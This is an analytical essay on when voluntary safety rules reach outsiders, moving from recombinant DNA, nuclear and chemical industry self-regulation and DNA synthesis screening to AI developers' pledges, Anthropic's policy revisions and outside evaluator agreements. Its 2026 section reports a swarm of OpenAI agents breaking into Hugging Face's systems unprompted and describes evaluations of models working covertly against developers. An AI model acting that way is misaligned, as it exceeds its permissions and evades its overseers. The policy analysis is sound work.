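Scientific societies and trade associations, like participants in the AI dialogues, cannot order a laboratory to do anything. Yet non-members sometimes follow the rules these groups wrote for themselves, usually because a gatekeeper makes compliance a condition of something they need. A gatekeeper can be a funder who refuses a grant, an insurer who refuses cover, a journal that rejects a paper, a customer who buys elsewhere or a regulator who withholds a licence.

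Let g be what an outsider gets from the gatekeeper, a what it could get from the best alternative, p the chance that the gatekeeper discovers a breach, and c the cost of following the rule. The outsider does better to follow it when

p(g − a) > c.

Suppose that quarry C's insurance is worth 10 and a winter stop costs it 3. If the only insurer requires the stop and always finds out about a blast, C would lose 10 by blasting, so it stops. If a second insurer offers cover worth 8 without the condition, C would lose only 2, so it blasts. C also blasts if there is no second insurer but the first would find out only one time in five, because its expected loss is again 2. The number of quarries that signed the pact doesn't affect C's choice. A and B influence C only if they persuade the insurer to adopt their rule.

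### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting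 early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the pause, but it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected the world's laboratories, so the safer claim is that no breach became known.

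Researchers gave up little by observing the pause, which covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon review it. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique and so gave up more than most. Few laboratories could do the work, and they relied on one another for materials. Cohen had already required researchers who wanted his plasmid, a small ring of DNA used for copying genes, to promise in writing not to use it for certain risky experiments. Most of the researchers also depended on public grants, and anyone tempted to ignore the letter could see that its signatories were asking the largest funder in the field to write rules.

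Time's *Doomsday* found no such attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The appeal failed at first because a group in Paris published anyway. In 1940, American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee that could hold them back.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They decided that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to its risk, including sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory ("biological containment"). They postponed a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill.

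The scientists at Asilomar had no more authority than Berg's group, but NIH had more. It released guidelines on 23 June 1976 that took effect that day in its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and it expected other laboratories to adopt them (NIH 1976). A committee of federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from the researchers those agencies funded (Congressional Research Service 1982).

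Companies that paid for their own research could not be penalized by losing a grant. Congress considered extending the guidelines to industry but passed no law, so the government could not impose them on private laboratories. It instead offered to process their patent applications faster if they certified compliance, as *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes. This gave no incentive to companies that preferred to keep their methods secret. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone working with recombinant DNA there, which gave companies in Cambridge a legal duty that their competitors elsewhere did not have.

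### The gene-edited twins

In December 2015 the organising committee of an international summit in Washington issued a statement on heritable gene editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations inherit. The summit's hosts included the US and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society. The committee said it would be irresponsible to use such editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that it was appropriate.

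In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter human cells. Most scientists who commented condemned him, including many in China.

He Jiankui avoided the people who could have stopped him. He was on unpaid leave from his university and had raised money himself, and Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged his ethical approval. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and some objected, but they controlled nothing he needed. A journal could still reject his paper, but only after the gene-edited girls had been born. China's 2003 guidelines banned the procedure but set no clear penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

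Berg's group had asked for a short pause in two specific experiments, while the 2015 committee set conditions without a date or anyone to decide when they had been met. The incentives also differed. A biologist who ignored the pause in 1974 would have gained a few months on routine work, whereas He Jiankui expected to be remembered for a historic first. A funder's threat to withhold the next grant may have little influence on someone who needs to do an experiment only once.

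### The nuclear institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel set up by President Carter recommended a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear utilities founded it that year, and all of them joined.

The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which the political scientist Joseph Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews. The title echoes INPO's founding chairman, who said after Three Mile Island that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Another accident anywhere in the country could turn the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) against every plant.

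INPO sends teams, including engineers on loan from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives then meet in private and learn how their plants compare. The utilities' own mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has considered the grades when setting premiums. A utility would struggle to find comparable cover elsewhere. If these pressures fail, the NRC can close a plant.

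These pressures worked together at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, was busy building another plant. Peach Bottom's operators slept on duty, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* reports that managers knew and tolerated it.

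The NRC ordered both Peach Bottom reactors shut on 31 March 1987. According to Three Mile Island Alert, an INPO visit that October found little sign that the company had held its senior managers to account. *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The utility's chairman and president left in early 1988, and the first reactor restarted in 1989.

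For more than two years, Philadelphia Electric's peers knew that the plant was getting worse but could not make the company fix it. Their criticism carried more weight once the reactors were idle and the owner needed to convince the NRC that it had changed. INPO has also twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case, according to King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

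A backup regulator helps only if utilities expect it to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom order, that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

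After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that the body might have shared its evaluations of drilling projects with insurers and regulators. The oil industry instead set up a safety centre within its own lobbying association that had no comparable power to affect a company's insurance or licence.

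### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no specific amount, and companies assessed their own progress. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, partly because competition law limits how far companies can punish one another.

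King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size making similar products.

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They found no sign in either analysis that members improved faster.

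King and Lenox also looked at how quickly total emissions fell before and after 1990. The annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. They suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. If so, the promise constrained outsiders more than the companies that made it. But Congress also strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the public had only recently gained access to the emissions reports. Either change could have pushed non-members to improve without Responsible Care.

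A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It used reasons for joining that should not affect the plant being studied. For example, if pressure on a company's New Jersey plant leads the company to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-members, at a time when pollution was falling by 4% a year on average. An earlier manuscript had found no change on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither the manuscript nor the published study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

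Using similar methods, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants.

One reason may be that companies suffer from each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost those companies about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible after Responsible Care began. An explosion makes the news and frightens investors more than a slow annual release of solvent usually does, so members had more reason to press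 each other about accidents than about emissions.

Members also ran thousands of plant tours and spent millions on advertising, which may have reassured investors, so the fall in these losses does not prove that plants became safer. Companies outside Responsible Care gained as much protection as those inside it, so they could free ride on the programme's reputation.

Few gatekeepers enforced the codes. Some codes called for members to audit their suppliers and customers, so a trucking firm that wanted a member's business might have to comply. Insurers could have rewarded careful companies, but after Bhopal some treated every chemical operation as dangerous, and so gave outsiders no reason to follow the codes.

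From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses his research, gave an optimistic view of this requirement and of a new system for disciplining laggards. Two later studies, both covering 1996 to 2010, found no detectable benefit from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities.

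This may be because auditors check whether companies' policies and procedures match the programme's specifications, as the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* explains. A factory can have excellent procedures and still pollute more than its neighbour. The American Chemistry Council (2025) states that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without figures for non-members, we cannot tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

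### DNA made to order

Researchers can order DNA from companies that manufacture it to a given sequence, instead of copying it from living things. A malicious customer might order parts of a dangerous virus this way. In 2009 several suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. They compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse the order if they cannot resolve a concern.

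The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, excluding the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. This share is a poor measure of safety, because a malicious customer needs only one willing supplier. Screening costs money, so suppliers outside the consortium can charge less, and they can also take orders that members refuse.

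Belonging to the consortium doesn't guarantee effective screening either. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 suppliers, including consortium members, had shipped them.

The US government has tried to reach the remaining suppliers through their customers. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they screened orders. If screening cost 5, for example, a supplier outside the consortium that earned 30 from federally funded laboratories would do better to screen, but one that earned only 3 from them would do better to lose their business. The framework therefore put least pressure on suppliers that sold mainly to private companies or abroad, much as the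 1976 guidelines had not reached companies without grants.

The condition was due to take effect in the spring of 2025. That May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, which left it on hold. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed the same idea and called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own declarations. Officials missed the August deadline and had still not issued a new version at the start of 2026. Early that year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen. If passed, it would apply to suppliers regardless of who their customers were. At the time, export controls and rules on dangerous pathogens covered some sequences, but no general federal law required American suppliers to screen their orders.

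### When the rules reached outsiders

| Case | Number of actors | Exposure to one member's accident | Gatekeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories in 1974, many more later | High, since an accident could bring restrictions on the whole field | Informal in 1974, federal funders from 1976 |
| Heritable gene editing | Any group with a skilled embryologist | Damage to the field's reputation | None that acted in time |
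| Nuclear power | A few dozen utilities | Very high | Insurer and regulator |
| Chemicals | About 1,500 firms | High after Bhopal | Weak, mainly members buying from or selling to outsiders |
| DNA synthesis | Suppliers in many countries | Uncertain, with no known attack using ordered DNA | Federal funders, with their condition in suspense in early 2026 |

Nuclear power and chemicals differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which mattered most. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant is a more informative case. There were few nuclear utilities, and they feared each other's accidents, but Philadelphia Electric still ignored its peers until the NRC closed the plant. In the chemical industry, certification brought in auditors but gave no one outside the industry a new reason to withhold anything from poor performers, and neither pollution nor accidents measurably changed.

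The 1974 pause shows that a narrow, temporary rule that is cheap to follow can spread with little more than informal pressure from colleagues. Screening DNA orders is harder to sustain because it costs money on every order and has no end date.

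## What AI developers have promised, kept and obtained from rivals

A DNA supplier that screens its orders can lose business to one that doesn't. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, face a similar problem. A developer that holds a model back for more testing gives its rivals time to overtake it.

Developers have nevertheless made many safety promises. These take four forms, which give rivals different reasons to respond.

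| Form | Example | What it promises | Who can change it | What rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and a pause if the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic's board | Several wrote similar policies |
| Parallel pledges to a government | White House commitments (2023) | Testing, security and public reporting | Each company for itself | Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024 |
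| A promise matched by a rival | Outside evaluators at Anthropic (2026) | "ongoing, employee-like access" | Each company for itself | OpenAI promised the same, then agreed to less |
| A promise conditional on rivals | OpenAI Charter (2018) | To stop competing with a careful project that is close to general AI | OpenAI | None is known to have received OpenAI's help |

In each case the company can drop its promise without asking a rival, though that does not settle whether a court would penalise it for doing so.

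### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

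The wording left large gaps. The July version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" meant the frontier at any given time, a company that stayed just behind the leader would never have had a model covered by the commitments. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

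In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models internally. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

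| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Average of all 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangers | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Share information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
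| Label AI-generated content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 53% |

Of the other ten companies, IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43% and Apple 13%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored about 37%.

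The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and at full marks in a chart. Palantir's overall score adds up only if the zero is correct, so the intended average is probably 17%. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing adequate about how they protect their weights.

The 92% average for labelling content overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

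A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but, perhaps for good reasons, says nothing publicly about it scores zero. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The scoring could also be too generous, because a company could earn a point for a published practice that it neglected or that another of its practices undermined. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

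The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, at 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better, which is the same selection problem that complicates the evidence on armed groups. The study measures how much the signatories disclosed. It cannot show that signing changed their conduct, because it has no scores from before the companies signed or for companies that never signed.

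### The frameworks promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many had already signed the White House commitments, but the new signatories included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

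METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of such frameworks. By the end of 2025 it listed twelve companies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The count could be different if it included companies' general statements about responsible AI, which don't say at what point they would stop. xAI had only a draft ready in time for the Paris summit and finished its framework that August, after missing its own deadline.

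Ten of the 16 companies published a framework, which is a fair record for a promise that nobody could enforce. But publishing a framework is the easy part of the Seoul commitments. Each company also promised not to develop a model that poses intolerable danger. Because each company sets its own threshold for intolerable danger, it can avoid breaking that promise by raising the threshold.

In January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 began requiring the largest American developers to publish a framework, which had been voluntary. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a developer can satisfy a legal requirement with one document and run its business by another.

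### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards. Other leading developers then published their own policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The British government was also pressing companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

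Anthropic's board can amend the policy, and has done so repeatedly. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete pointed out that the current policy did not define ASL-4 as promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy still lacked the tests for early warning signs that it had promised in 2023. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people would look.

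Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and removed the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now delay development only if it believed both that it had a significant lead over competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was serious. It also promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

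Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace for everyone. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters most when competition is close, which is when the new version no longer applies. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, thought the change was understandable but worried that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

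The company's argument is sound but incomplete. An unconditional pause gives rivals no reason to pause as well, as the free-riding model shows. But a company that fears being alone could promise to pause if its rivals did. Anthropic's new condition for delaying depends instead on its lead. A rival that slowed down would increase that lead and make Anthropic's own delay more likely, but few companies would find it attractive to fall further behind in exchange.

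The rewrite also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic could reply that it is entitled to set its own thresholds. That may well be correct, and it shows how little the commitments constrain a signatory that changes its mind.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the final stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, might become a race without time for safety precautions. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

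The promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival is careful enough, and how close the rival is to AGI. The charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so a rival that met the conditions would still have to negotiate what help it got. OpenAI still published the charter at the start of 2026 but is not known ever to have declared the conditions met. The clause is best regarded as dormant, and OpenAI can keep it for years without doing anything differently.

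If rivals had believed the clause, it would have given them a reason to be careful, since a leading developer could expect OpenAI's help only if it had been careful. For this incentive to work, rivals would also have needed to know in advance how OpenAI would judge them.

By contrast, under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, and say publicly what it was doing. The clause protects OpenAI from being undercut, but it also means that one reckless outsider could lead OpenAI to loosen promises it would otherwise have kept.

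### September 2026

In July 2026, without being told to, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title became the name for a cautious slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked to the letter in an essay dated 12 September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and their progress could outpace people's ability to control them. Second, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from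 those of 2023.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much as an employee would have. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
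3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei set no limit on Anthropic's own progress and said that pacing did not mean halting training, although his statement that "we must slow the pace" reads like a promise. The slowdown was a proposal for a pacing agreement, an understanding among developers to slow the growth of capabilities together. The evaluators came first because without them nobody could tell whether a company was keeping such an agreement.

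Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. This is the clearest case of one developer's promise drawing a similar one from a rival, though Altman did not make his promise conditional on Anthropic keeping its own.

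He also agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, but gave no figure or date. Musk replied "Dario is right" and later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

Withholding a model from the public would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Capabilities might grow as fast as before even if the public saw fewer new products.

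Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took a different view, suggesting on 15 September that the industry had no need to slow down together. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Such a delay may well prevent harm, but rivals cannot plan around one that nobody promised in advance, and Meta's gave them no reason to wait.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) lists the six as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called the document "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

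The one-page accord calls for four layers of control in each company:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

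The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so the accord includes the checking in Amodei's plan but not the pacing. It also sets a lower standard for the checking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. A company could comply by having an auditor visit twice a year, while an evaluator with an employee's access would be there every week and could notice things that nobody thought to show an auditor.

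The accord got Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to accept some form of outside check, which Altman's reply to Amodei had not done. The four companies had made no promise about outside evaluators on 12 September, 17 days earlier. Amodei's proposal may have influenced the terms, but the Hugging Face incident had given the government its own reasons to act.

### What the evaluators were allowed to see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Their access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

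Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the withheld information. The talks had been difficult. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needed permission to publish.

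OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Each received a defined task:

- **METR** would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- **Apollo Research** would send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Transluce** would spend about six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models' behaviour after training.
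- **Goodfire** would analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

This is less than Altman promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors but points out that the engagements are short, that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei's proposal made that check a central part of an evaluator's job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge.

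The publication terms vary too. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

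Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often chooses which employees the assessors may meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. The article also describes an earlier inquiry, after the Hugging Face attack, that shows why time and access matter. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in all at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

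OpenAI argues that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised such arrangements. It calls the agreements a first phase. These points are reasonable, since Anthropic also withholds some material and chooses its own evaluators. Still, on the published terms, METR can examine far more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it announced the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said they supported its commitments under the White House accord. Four limited assessments may well satisfy that accord. A company that has made a strong pledge to one other company and a weaker one alongside many can therefore replace the first with the second, if it gets to say which one it is keeping.

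It is also unclear which pressure produced the agreements. OpenAI had to consider Anthropic's example, Altman's public promise, the accord and the aftermath of the July attack, and California sued the company the same week. Anthropic's promise probably prompted Altman's pledge, but how much it contributed to what OpenAI did two months later is much less certain.

### Dates for the accord

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human help), and pacing the frontier. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. The law would apply speed limits to every developer, including those that had made no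 promises.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, attended in its place. According to the White House statement, which CNA reported, the companies accepted these dates:

| Date | What the companies accepted |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
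| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the statement lets the companies decide what the minimum standards contain, and they agreed only to aim for the board committee. No deadline had passed by early December, so the accord had no compliance record yet.

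The agreements with evaluators are more advanced and also concern checking. None of the steps taken between September and December shows that a developer slowed down because a rival had promised to do the same.

### Developers outside the pledges

Microsoft signed commitments in 2023 and again at Seoul. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House ceremony in September 2026 but did not sign the accord, and neither did Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. Not signing does not release either company from its earlier commitments, but neither has accepted any of the new dates.

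No Chinese developer signed the 2023 commitments or the accord, and Zhipu AI was the only one among the original signatories at Seoul. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have released some of the strongest Chinese models, were not on that list. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These partly overlapped with the Seoul text, which may have served as a model but gave none of these companies a duty to anyone abroad.

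Many of the developers outside the pledges release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model, and much of what the American companies promised, such as monitoring a model in use, does not work when the model runs on someone else's computer. Meta and Nvidia signed pledges but face the same problem, because they have released open-weight models too.

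How much the outsiders matter to a slowdown depends partly on how far behind they are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If American developers slowed to half their previous speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the Americans would lose one month of their lead every two months, and a seven-month lead would be gone after 14 months. By then the slowdown would have delayed American progress by seven months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

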